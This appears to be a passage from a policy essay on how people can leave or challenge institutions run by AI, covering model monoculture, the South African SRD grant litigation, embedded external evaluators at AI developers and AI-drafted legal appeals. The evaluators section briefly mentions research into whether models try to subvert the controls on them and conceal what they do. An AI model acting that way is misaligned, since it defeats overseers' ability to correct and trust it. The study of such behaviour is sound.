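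Copies of a single model come close to a monoculture. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten copies on 50 forecasting questions and found a correlation of about 0.68 between their errors, where 1 would mean identical errors. The ten copies were therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. By the same arithmetic, an applicant who visits ten lenders that use copies of one model gets fewer than two independent opinions.

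Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones now on sale, which need to be tested separately. The results also depend on what counts as independent. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that anyone who measures monoculture has to choose a baseline, and a set of models and questions to compare. Suppose that, of three wrong answers, 70% of mistaken models give one and 15% give each of the others. Two models that err independently would then agree 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. The choice of baseline matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters little to a rejected applicant, who has nowhere else to go whether they agree because they share training data or because the same mistake is easy to make.

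Lenders could often vary their models without losing accuracy, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. In an earlier example, 60 of 100 equally good models refused an applicant. If ten lenders each picked one of the 100 at random, the chance that all ten would refuse her would be about 0.6%, compared with 60% if they all bought the same one. No single lender has much reason to vary its models, so a regulator would probably have to measure how many applicants every lender refuses. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but that few studies have looked at correlations across firms.

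Taylor thinks voice should have almost no role in the economy, except in marginal cases, if markets are competitive and people can afford to leave. Shared models are a serious problem for this view, because ten lenders could compete fiercely on interest rates and still all refuse the same applicant if they use the same model.

### Which exits the law protects

A customer can sometimes stay with an institution and avoid only its AI system. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how, after hackers took $125 from Amy Pollick's PayPal account, an AI assistant offered four times to connect her to a person and repeated the offer each time she typed "yes". In 2024 the White House promised that the US consumer finance regulator would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing one button, but the regulator never proposed one. Newer state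 laws mostly cover more serious matters such as health care, credit and jobs, and they tend to provide human review of an AI system's decisions rather than the option of dealing with a person instead.

California comes closer to offering an exit. From 2027, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must let consumers opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The business can therefore choose whether to give consumers exit or voice, although an appeal is more likely to succeed when the consumer could also leave.

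From June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance lets consumers ask for a person when a firm uses chatbots or similar tools to explain a contract. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general right to deal with institutions on paper or in person. But EU law forbids disadvantaging people for not using the new European digital identity wallet, and a similar rule could protect people who avoid AI systems.

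Data portability is better established. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people take the data they gave a company to a competitor, if the company processes it automatically under a contract or with their consent. It does not generally cover the company's own conclusions, such as a risk score. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for gig workers by including their ratings and reviews, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. European and British payment rules let customers authorize another firm to read their bank account data. The borrower whose lender recorded the wrong income could use this to show another lender what she earns. People need to control which records move, because leaving would be pointless if a mistaken fraud flag followed the driver to his next company.

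Interoperability lets someone leave a service and still deal with the people who stay. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that request it. This helps people leave a messaging app, but lenders and employers have no comparable duty.

Institutions also need to be able to leave their suppliers. A benefits agency that can't drop its AI supplier has little control over what the supplier changes. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. The Act probably covers many AI models that run on a supplier's computers. An agency that switched would still have to retest its instructions and thresholds on the new model, which could take longer than moving the data.

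Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, give the agency a more secure way to leave its supplier, because it can run its own copy that the developer can't alter. The agency then needs staff who can maintain the model, and the license may restrict how it uses the model. Claimants would still depend on the agency, and if every agency downloaded the same model, they would again face a monoculture.

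People can also move to a place with better rules. Taylor describes how Black Americans who left the segregated South put pressure on some Southern cities and states, which wanted to keep their cheap labor, to crack down on lynching and improve schooling. Taylor concedes that most of the progress came through votes and courts. Moving is expensive, and Americans who change states can lose welfare support. Few people would move to get a human reviewer, and moving would achieve little if both states had bought the same eligibility software.

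The people who left the South had leverage because employers needed their work. Leaving, like striking, would put less pressure on institutions that had machines to do the work, and a government might even save money on benefits if people left.

### Institutions nobody can leave

Defendants, taxpayers and people stopped by the police cannot choose a different court, tax office or police force. Taylor accepts that nothing can replace voice in dealing with a national state, because emigrating is so hard. Anyone who needs benefits is similarly unable to leave the benefits agency. People also cannot leave some private bodies, such as credit agencies, because lenders choose which agency scores an applicant.

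When people can't easily leave an institution, their protection has to come almost entirely from limits on its power. It seems reasonable to require stronger rights to challenge an institution's decisions the harder it is to leave. For example, a tax office that freezes bank accounts needs an independent tribunal, while a music streaming service can manage without one.

Shared models are especially dangerous when people have no option to leave. A defendant's main protection against a police mistake is that prosecutors and judges review the case separately. If all three relied on the same model to summarize the evidence, one omission could mislead them all, and the defendant could not take the case elsewhere.

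People can still have some choice *within* such an institution. A tax office can accept paper returns and a court can offer a hearing before a judge without letting anyone escape the tax or the verdict. Rich people often have more choice, because they can pay for private arbitration or move their tax residence abroad. By Hirschman's reasoning, their departure could make the public institution worse for everyone else, since they are among the people officials find hardest to ignore.

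### Keeping the human channel usable

A human channel may remain officially available but become so slow and poor that nobody would choose it. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a month. Of these, 9,000 are simple and take a clerk 10 minutes each, and 1,000 are hard and take 110 minutes each, so the average is 20 minutes. If the simple cases move to an AI system and the office still budgets 20 minutes for each remaining case, its clerks have 20,000 minutes for 110,000 minutes of work. The queue grows, and managers may take it as proof that human service is inefficient. Confident people with simple cases will have left by then, so fewer of those still waiting will know how to complain.

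The channel can also become stigmatized. A lender might notice that applicants who ask for a person default more often, and start to treat the request as a warning sign. Applicants with good records would then avoid asking, which would make those who still ask look even riskier.

An institution could prevent much of this by funding the human channel based on the hours its cases take, and by holding both channels to the same deadlines. The law could forbid using someone's choice of channel as evidence about her. The office could send a random 5% of the simple cases to its clerks. That would add 450 cases and 4,500 minutes a month, or about 4% to the work the hard cases already require. Clerks would keep seeing ordinary cases, and a human decision on someone's file would no longer show that she had asked for one. The office could also compare the clerks' results with the AI system's on similar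 cases.

Clerks may well be less accurate. Suppose the AI system wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims and clerks wrongly refuse 3%. Someone with a valid claim who went straight to a clerk would triple her risk of a wrong refusal. But if the two err independently, both would refuse only 3 valid claims in 10,000. The human channel would then be most useful to people whom the AI system had already refused, provided that the clerk decided without first seeing its answer.

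## Organizations strong enough to challenge AI-run institutions

People who cannot leave an institution have to fight it, and few can do that alone. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a firm could be restrained by strong organizations on the other side of its bargains, whereas most economists looked to its competitors. A steel company faced a steelworkers' union, and a food manufacturer faced grocery chains big enough to demand lower prices. Galbraith called this "countervailing power". He expected it to grow wherever power was concentrated, because people gain by organizing against concentrated power. But he thought weak groups often needed the state's help, as American unions did in the 1930s.

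Organizations make challenges affordable by splitting the cost. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 20,000 people, each of whom loses 1,500, and a court case would cost 400,000. Together they have lost 30 million, but it would make no sense for any of them to pay for the case alone. If each gave 20, they could cover the full cost. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that each person would still do better to let the others pay, because she would benefit from a new rule whether or not she contributed. Such groups are therefore hard to form, even when each person's share of the cost is small compared with her loss.

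An organization can also find patterns that a claimant with one refusal letter cannot see. An advocacy group with 500 letters may notice that 60 of them came after a relative had sent the claimant money. People who contact the group are not a random sample, so the group can use the letters to show that a fault exists but not how common it is. Organizations can protect people from retaliation too. A driver who fears losing trips if he complains can let an association complain for many drivers at once, as one did for the French drivers in the Uber case.

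### What each kind of organization can compel

The powers in this table vary by country, but the pattern is typical of democracies.

| Body | Documents | A hearing | A halt | A rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Sometimes, for bargaining | Yes, if the employer must bargain | By striking | By agreement |
| Advocacy group | Through information requests | Through a court | Through a court | Through a court |
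| Press | Through information requests | No | No | No |
| Opposition party | Often, through committees | It can question ministers | Rarely | Rarely |
| Ombudsman | Yes | Yes | Usually not | It can only recommend one |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Often | Within its remit |
| Court | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can strike down unlawful rules |
| Independent evaluator | Those its contract covers | No | No | No |

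Courts have the most power to compel an institution to act, but they cannot start a case themselves. Journalists and advocacy groups can find a case and collect the evidence for it, even though they have little power to compel anyone. A country with excellent courts and no such groups would probably leave many unlawful rules in place.

### The South African grant case

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for working-age adults with little or no income. It initially paid 350 rand a month and now pays 370, or about $23. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes it as the country's first large social grant to be fully digital in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026).

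From April 2022 people could apply for the grant only online. The social security agency's software looked for each applicant in government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register. It also checked with the banks how much money had reached the applicant's account that month. If the bank's records and the databases disagreed, the agency relied on the bank's records. It refused anyone whose deposits exceeded the income threshold, later set at 624 rand, whatever the money was for. A woman whose brother sent her 700 rand to pass on to their mother would lose the grant. She could appeal online, but the rules barred new evidence, so she could not send a letter from her brother.

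Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, according to Judge Twala's High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process, but the same regulations cut the income threshold from 595 to 350 rand. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69%. Nearly all of the drop in approvals therefore came from people who did not apply under the new rules, and they would not appear in any record of refusals or appeals.

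Organizations challenged the rules twice. Black Sash, a civil society group, sued over the threshold in June 2022, and the government settled by raising it to 624 rand. In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement that organizes working-class communities, sued over the online system and the checks, on their own behalf and in the public interest. Lawyers from the Socio-Economic Rights Institute represented them. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, 79 applicants gave sworn statements. Some described refusals caused by database errors. The government did not answer this evidence, so the judge accepted it.

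The National Treasury argued that the checks prevented fraud, and that counting only regular income would cost up to 60 billion rand a year. Twala agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards but concluded that the government was using these to save money by excluding people who qualified. The government knew that about 18.3 million people met the criteria but had budgeted for 10.5 million. In its own reports, the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument.

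In January 2025 the court declared the database and bank checks invalid. It also ordered the government to:

- let people apply at the agency's offices
- count only regular payments as income
- accept new evidence in appeals
- produce plans within four months for raising the grant, and for paying the 10–15% of successful applicants who received nothing in a given month
- pay the challengers' legal costs.

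Twala left the size of the grant to the government, but let the challengers return to court if it did not carry out the plans. They lost on one point because he saw nothing wrong with asking applicants how they supported themselves.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and said that 99% of appeals failed. That failure rate does little to show that the first decisions were correct if appellants cannot submit the evidence that would prove a mistake.

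GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury put the cost of the changes at 93 to 139 billion rand a year. The agency's lawyer said that replacing automation with human processing for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The challengers' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that the online system could stay and that only the minority who cannot use it would apply in person. This answers the objection well for applications but not for the checks, because the ruling leaves the agency with little beyond applicants' declarations and a questionnaire. The agency could perhaps keep the checks if it responded to a suspicious deposit by asking the applicant about it rather than refusing her.

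As of 25 November 2026, the court had not ruled, Damons reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). The agency was still checking bank accounts every month at the time of the hearing. More than three years after the challengers sued, the woman whose brother sent her money could still lose her grant.

The checks appear to be simple record matching, far less advanced than current AI. But according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, the Global Center on AI Governance has joined the appeal as a friend of the court and argues that such technologies can be harmful and discriminatory without safeguards. A ruling could therefore affect how South African agencies use more advanced systems.

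### Evaluators inside AI companies

An agency that rents an AI model depends on a developer whose work outsiders can hardly see. Evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that point is too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally, and because much depends on the developer's own monitoring. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

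Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work using company laptops, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

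OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

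Delays could matter more than redactions. If a company releases a new model every three months, a report that comes out three months late describes a model that many customers have already replaced. This makes the right to discuss restrictions in public valuable, because Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work and readers can at least tell when the company has kept something from it.

These evaluators study whether models are safe and do what their developers intend. They cannot reopen a benefit claim, but their findings could help a claimant's lawyer, for instance by showing that a model tends to conceal what it is doing.

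In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and its promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism, but the company could still end the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's program but similarly points out that nobody was forcing the company to do anything.

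By Pettit's standard, a check that a company can end at will, such as evaluators it can dismiss, leaves the company's power uncontrolled. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices.

The arrangements still provide some check, because a company that expelled its evaluators after a critical report would embarrass itself in front of customers and lawmakers. A law could make that check much stronger by requiring developers to admit evaluators, having a public body choose and pay them, and letting them publish a final report if a developer ends their access.

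### Challenging an institution that does not need you

Unions would lose dues and the power to strike if AI did most of the work. The people who rely on the South African grant are already close to this position, since most have little or no paid work to withdraw. But they had votes, a constitutional right to social assistance, courts that let organizations sue on their behalf, and lawyers and researchers who stayed with the case for years. These were enough to win in the High Court, which suggests that people can keep some influence without jobs. However, the ruling has not yet changed the bank checks, and it depended on institutions that a hostile government could weaken.

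Guaranteed funding would make such cases less dependent on luck. If an agency saves 100 million a year by automating claims, a 1% levy on those savings would give challengers 1 million, enough for perhaps eight lawyers and analysts. The agency should not control the payments, because it could cut them after losing a case. Each claimant could instead receive a voucher worth 5 to give to a group they trust, much as Seattle gives residents vouchers for political candidates. A million claimants would provide 5 million, and a group that ignored them would lose its income. Small minorities would raise little this way, so they would need a separate fund.

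Rules on legal costs also affect whether an organization can afford to go to court. South African courts generally do not make people who lose a constitutional case against the state pay the state's costs, unless the case was frivolous or otherwise improper. Where losers do pay, a group with a 60% chance of winning may still decide not to sue, because a loss could bankrupt it. METR, which checks AI developers, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but a group that represents benefit claimants would probably find it much harder to raise that much.

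Groups also need standing to bring a case. South Africa's constitution lets people sue in the public interest, whereas US federal courts generally require a concrete injury to the organization or one of its members. Cohen and Suzor warn that looser rules on standing achieve little unless the law also sets limits that a court can enforce. The South African challengers could rely on a constitutional right to social assistance, but many countries have no such right. Cohen and Suzor also suggest letting public interest groups enforce the contracts under which governments buy AI. If a supplier promised an error rate below 2% and delivered 5%, a claimants' group could enforce the contract even if the agency preferred not to.

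Collective bargaining over AI works well while employers need the workers. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, when the studios had no good substitute for them. German works councils, which employees elect, depend less on strikes because an employer needs the council's agreement or an arbitration panel's ruling to introduce software capable of monitoring staff. But a firm with no employees has no works council, and neither model includes customers or claimants. Lawmakers could give organizations of customers or claimants a similar right to bargain. Cohen and Suzor mention laws that made digital platforms negotiate with news publishers as a flawed precedent.

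Challengers may also need data and computing power. Testing an agency's model on 1,000 files, with 20 variations of each file and 10 runs of each variation, would take 200,000 runs and cost $4,000 at 2 cents a run. A group that could afford a lawyer could afford this, so a right of access to the model and the files seems more urgent than free computing. Investigating how a developer trained a model would cost far more, and a public computing fund could help with that. Cohen and Suzor discuss data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and negotiate over its use. These cooperatives would have leverage only while developers needed the data and could not get it elsewhere, so they could weaken in the same way as unions.

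Legal standing and independent funding look the most durable of these proposals, because they can work even if the institution needs nothing from the people who challenge it. But they require a legislature willing to enact them and a government that obeys the courts.

### Capture, obstruction and self-appointed leaders

An organization can become too close to the institution it is supposed to challenge. In a passage quoted by Gyges, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that hosts some AI company employees. These ties probably also help it recruit people who understand the models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocol covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules deal with money better than with friendship or an evaluator's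 wish to be invited back. It would help to have several evaluators examine the same question, provided they did not all come from the same small community. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter as well as access.

A strong organization can also make a deal at other people's expense. The economist George Stigler argued against Galbraith that two powerful parties might share the gains. For example, a union might let a benefits agency automate its decisions in return for job guarantees for current staff, a deal that would do nothing for claimants.

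Some people worry more that challengers will block useful systems. The South African government has put a new basic income policy on hold until the appeal court rules, and a deputy minister complained that the government's efforts to speed up the policy had been delayed. About 8 million people receive the present grant, so the delay could harm many people. But the Treasury insisted on waiting, and the government chose to appeal. Parts of the High Court's order were also very modest, adding seven words to a regulation to allow applications in person and deleting the word "not" to allow new evidence in appeals. Courts can reduce obstruction by changing only the unlawful part of a system and giving the institution time to replace it. The government requested two years, which Twala thought was too long for people who did not know where their next meal would come from.

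The challengers may also not have been chosen by the people they act for. No grant recipient elected the Institute for Economic Justice, and leaders of large membership organizations often stay in office for years with little opposition. This matters more when an organization can settle or bargain than when a judge decides the case on its merits. The Black Sash settlement fixed the income threshold for millions of people, few of whom can have had any say in the figure. Organizations with that power should have to hold elections, publish their accounts and let the people affected object before a deal becomes final.

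## AI advocates and AI reviewers

A person with no organization behind her can now ask an AI system to write her appeal, often for free. Most people wronged by an institution never challenge it, so cheap help could correct many errors that nobody hears about today. The extra appeals could also overwhelm tribunals, and institutions may respond by making appeals harder to file or by having AI judge them.

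### From a refusal letter to an appeal

Some companies sell AI tools for fighting health insurers. With Counterforce Health's product, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes, a patient uploads the denial letter and her insurance documents, and the software drafts an appeal. Imagine that an insurer refuses to pay for a back scan because the patient has not had six weeks of physical therapy. An AI system could:

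- take the insurer's reason and the deadline for appeals from the letter
- find the clause behind that reason, and notice that it also allows a scan for anyone with numbness in a leg
- search her medical records and find a note from March in which her doctor recorded numbness
- draft a letter that quotes the clause, attaches the note and asks the insurer to pay.

A general-purpose chatbot can do much the same if she gives it the right documents. But it can misread a date, apply the wrong rule or invent a precedent, and it cannot easily tell whether her story is true. Justice Adam Hatcher is president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Dynamic Business reports that he tried ChatGPT and within 10 minutes had a claim with a partly invented story about a dismissal. ChatGPT suggested the claim could bring $15,000 to $40,000.

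Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes two of the commission's decisions from August 2026. Aldi dismissed Sadnan Khan three days before he reached the six months of service he needed to claim unfair dismissal. His AI-drafted submissions used the wrong end date for his service. Commission staff raised the problem within two days, and the member hearing the case later warned him twice in plain English, but he filed more AI-drafted arguments on the same point. The commission ordered him to pay $1,230 toward Aldi's costs. Baker, a casual academic, used AI to help argue that Macquarie University should treat him as a part-time employee, and won. The legal test in his case was fairly ordinary, so AI may have helped mostly by showing him that he had a claim.

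Lawyers also make mistakes when they use AI. In 2026, a British immigration tribunal criticized legal representatives who had cited cases that AI had invented, according to EIN (2026), an immigration law information service.

### Do AI-written challenges succeed?

In the US insurance marketplaces, patients appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers uphold 66% of the denials that patients do appeal, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. ValuePenguin's *How To Use AI To Take Control of Your Health Insurance* notes that some appeal companies say they succeed 75–80% of the time. The difference between that rate and the marketplaces' 34% doesn't show how much the AI contributes, because the companies' customers may have stronger cases than most, and about 81% of appeals in Medicare Advantage already succeed.

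*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI writing in complaints that people filed in US federal courts without a lawyer. Among the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The AI-looking complaints cited more law, but the few that reached judgment won no more often. The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made complaints worse, because some first-time filers might have filed nothing without it. About 79% of the AI-looking complaints came from apparent first-time filers, against 70% of the others.

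Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that outcomes for people without lawyers changed little overall. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% of resolved cases and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. Because many more people filed, quarterly settlements within 180 days of filing rose from about 390 to more than 900. AI may therefore help more people get settlements even if it doesn't improve each person's odds.

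AI could also lead people to drop lawyers who would have served them better. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models the choice between hiring a lawyer, representing oneself and giving up. In an invented example, a lawyer costs 4,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person representing herself wins 30% of the time and does work she values at 1,500. She gives up on claims worth less than 5,000, represents herself on claims up to about 8,300 and hires a lawyer above that. If AI reduces her work to the equivalent of 300, she represents herself on claims from 1,000 to about 12,300.

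People with claims between 1,000 and 5,000 can now afford a challenge. People with claims between 8,300 and 12,300 drop their lawyers and are better off on average, but they win half as often, so more of the institution's errors go uncorrected. Better AI would presumably raise the 30% win rate. Cohen-Sasson found no clear sign that people were dropping lawyers after ChatGPT's release. Filings with a lawyer fell by about 3%, while filings without one rose by 55%.

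This trend did not hold in the cases most like a benefits appeal, where the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points for Social Security and 3.7 points for immigration. Shah and Levy point out that someone asking a court to review an official decision has to find a legal error in an existing record, whereas an ordinary plaintiff mainly has to tell her story. Early chatbots were probably much better at telling stories than at finding legal errors. Newer models may be better at finding errors, but these data run only to 2025.

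### What has happened to caseloads

The Fair Work Commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) quotes a speech in which Hatcher said the commission received about 44,000 in 2024–25 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. He thinks AI is the only reasonable explanation for the increase. Between 40% and 50% of applicants say they used AI.

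In the US federal courts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases involving people without lawyers rose from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. British employment tribunals received 39% more individual claims in the year to March 2026 and resolved 12% fewer, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026). Complaints to the Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with British property businesses, were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier, according to Loc's *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (2026).

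People are also taking the British government to court more often. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) counts 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be 44% higher than the 3,647 applications in 2025. (The paper gives 36%, apparently because it divides the difference by the average of the two years.) The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI.

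Other causes matter too. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the American rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt was growing. In 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to sue for themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and found a relative increase of 6.6 points, or 5.7 after allowing for the earlier trend. This makes local changes in the courts an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out debt, because creditors do not pursue prisoners for credit card payments in the same way.

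Nearly 330,000 appeals against British public bodies were waiting in early 2026, twice as many as before the pandemic. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Rising demand has pushed tribunal backlogs to record levels* dates the growth to 2021–22 and largely attributes it to more people requesting services. Automated decisions might also produce appeals. Immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, and some lawyers partly blame the immigration department's automation, a claim the department denies (CJME, 2026).

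AI probably explains a good part of the rise at the Fair Work Commission and in the American courts, but it seems to explain much less of the backlog in British benefits and asylum appeals.

### A growing queue

A tribunal that decides 1,000 cases a month and receives 1,300 adds 300 to its backlog every month. After a year 3,600 people are waiting, and the tribunal takes over three and a half months to reach a new case. Some changes would make this better or worse:

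| Change | Cases waiting after a year | Time to reach a new case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 3.6 months |
| Each case takes 38% longer | 6,900 | 9.5 months |
| Staff quickly turn away 200 ineligible cases a month | 1,200 | 1.2 months |
| The tribunal can decide 30% more cases | 0 | No wait |
| An agency fixes a mistake that causes 300 appeals a month | 0 | No wait |
| A fee deters a quarter of appellants | 0 | No wait |

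For Americans without lawyers, the number of docket entries per case in the first 180 days has risen 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries are only a rough guide to judges' time, but AI makes it easy to file long documents as well as more of them.

Real queues can be much worse. In the last quarter of 2025, Britain's immigration tribunal received 32,000 appeals and resolved 14,000, according to EIN. At that rate, clearing its 139,000 open cases would take about two and a half years, even with no new appeals. A modest increase in capacity can keep a backlog from growing if it comes early. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* estimates that 13% more capacity would have offset the growth in the social security backlog since 2021–22, and 35% more would have done so in immigration and asylum.

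QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission has been told to cut its budget by about 11% after its workload grew by 75% in three years. The Commission has shortened its settlement conferences, according to So (2026), in *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads*. Since 20 October 2026, people who use generative AI to prepare a document for the Commission have had to disclose it, check that the contents are accurate and relevant, and make sure that witness statements reflect what the witness knows. These rules seem reasonable, provided that staff don't treat disclosure as a sign of a weak case.

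Fees would be a blunter response. In 2013 the British government began charging up to £1,200 to bring an employment claim, and claims fell by roughly two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, as the Supreme Court noted when it struck the fees down in 2017, so the fees had not filtered out weak cases.

### Will cheaper appeals deter bad decisions?

In the earlier illustration, wrongful refusals stopped being profitable once about 6% of victims appealed. Cheap AI help with appeals could raise that share above the threshold, say to 8%.

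But the institution has AI too. If AI cuts the cost of handling and losing an appeal from 5,000 to 500, the expected cost of a wrongful refusal falls to 28, far below the 200 the institution saves by refusing. Wrongful refusals would then save money unless at least 57% of victims appealed. Requiring the institution to pay 4,000 in compensation for each wrongful refusal it loses on appeal would raise the expected cost to 252. Without something like this, both sides could send each other more and more documents while the institution's decisions stayed the same. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, law professor Jennifer Oliva predicts that insurers will respond to patients' AI with more of their own, though she would rather see fewer illegal denials to begin with.

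### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully advocate for people's interests and can keep up with the competition that is replacing humans. This more ambitious form of AI help is one of their possible remedies for gradual disempowerment. They offer it as a research direction and stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

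A person can't keep up with an institution that makes thousands of decisions an hour, but an AI delegate could check every deduction from a claimant's benefits and object within minutes. It would help only if the claimant controlled it. A benefits agency might offer a free delegate on its website, and many claimants would accept, but the agency could then decide how hard the delegate argued. A company that can retrain the delegate overnight has similar power. At a minimum, the delegate's operator should owe the claimant the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client, and she should be able to take her file to another operator. She would also need confidentiality, because the law generally protects what people tell their lawyers but may not protect what they tell a chatbot.

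A law firm can't normally represent both sides in a dispute, but one AI developer could easily supply the same model to both the agency and the claimant. The model would tend to make the same mistakes in both roles, so the claimant's AI advocate might read her file, agree with the agency's mistaken refusal and tell her that she had no case. She would probably not appeal, and the error would not appear in any statistics. A second opinion from another developer's model would reduce this risk but not remove it.

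Rich people will probably have better legal help. In an October 2026 test of AI systems on complex legal work, cited by Zhang and colleagues, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks, so a good human lawyer is still worth paying for. The largest US law firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025 on nearly the same number of hours. In Zhang and colleagues' model, AI lets cheaper firms take the price-sensitive work, and the top firms can then charge their remaining clients more. Many people could end up relying on AI alone, while the rich also have an expensive human expert.

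The growth in US case filings has come mainly from people who are not the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented filers with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Given the rise in filings, that implies roughly 30% more filers with a waiver and 70% more without one, so poor people seem to be gaining access, but more slowly than others.

This inequality matters most when two parties are opponents, such as a tenant and a landlord. In a benefits appeal, a claimant loses little if her neighbor has a better AI advocate, though the neighbor's appeals may delay hers. It would also be much cheaper to give everyone a good AI advocate than a good lawyer. A legal aid organization could run one for all claimants and have human specialists take the cases that are difficult for it.

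Even a loyal delegate might argue in terms its owner couldn't follow. People already rely on lawyers they don't fully understand, but the client is still the one suing. The client chooses whether to sue and when to settle, and can ask another lawyer whether the first is any good. A claimant with a delegate should be able to say what she thinks the agency got wrong and what she wants, and to stop the case. Khan could have stopped his, but he apparently couldn't judge whether the commission or his AI tool was right about the date, which a person he trusted might have settled in five minutes.

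The problem gets worse if lawyers, journalists and officials can't follow the arguments between AI delegates and AI reviewers either. In disputes over welfare rules, for example, claimants could then keep winning and still have no say in what the rules become.

### Should AI review AI decisions?

AI reviewers could check the refusals that nobody appeals. In an earlier example, an institution refused 100,000 applications, 10,000 of them wrongly, and appeals corrected 400. Suppose an AI reviewer rechecked all 100,000 and flagged 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. It would send 10,500 cases to human reviewers, made up of 6,000 wrong refusals and 4,500 right ones. If the human reviewers recognized 80% of the wrong refusals sent to them, they would correct 4,800, twelve times as many as appeals did. With each person reviewing eight cases a day, this would take about six reviewers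 a year.

An AI reviewer is quick, and an auditor can test it on thousands of files with known errors. Human reviewers often defer to AI, so a good AI reviewer could be more likely than a tired official to disagree with the first decision.

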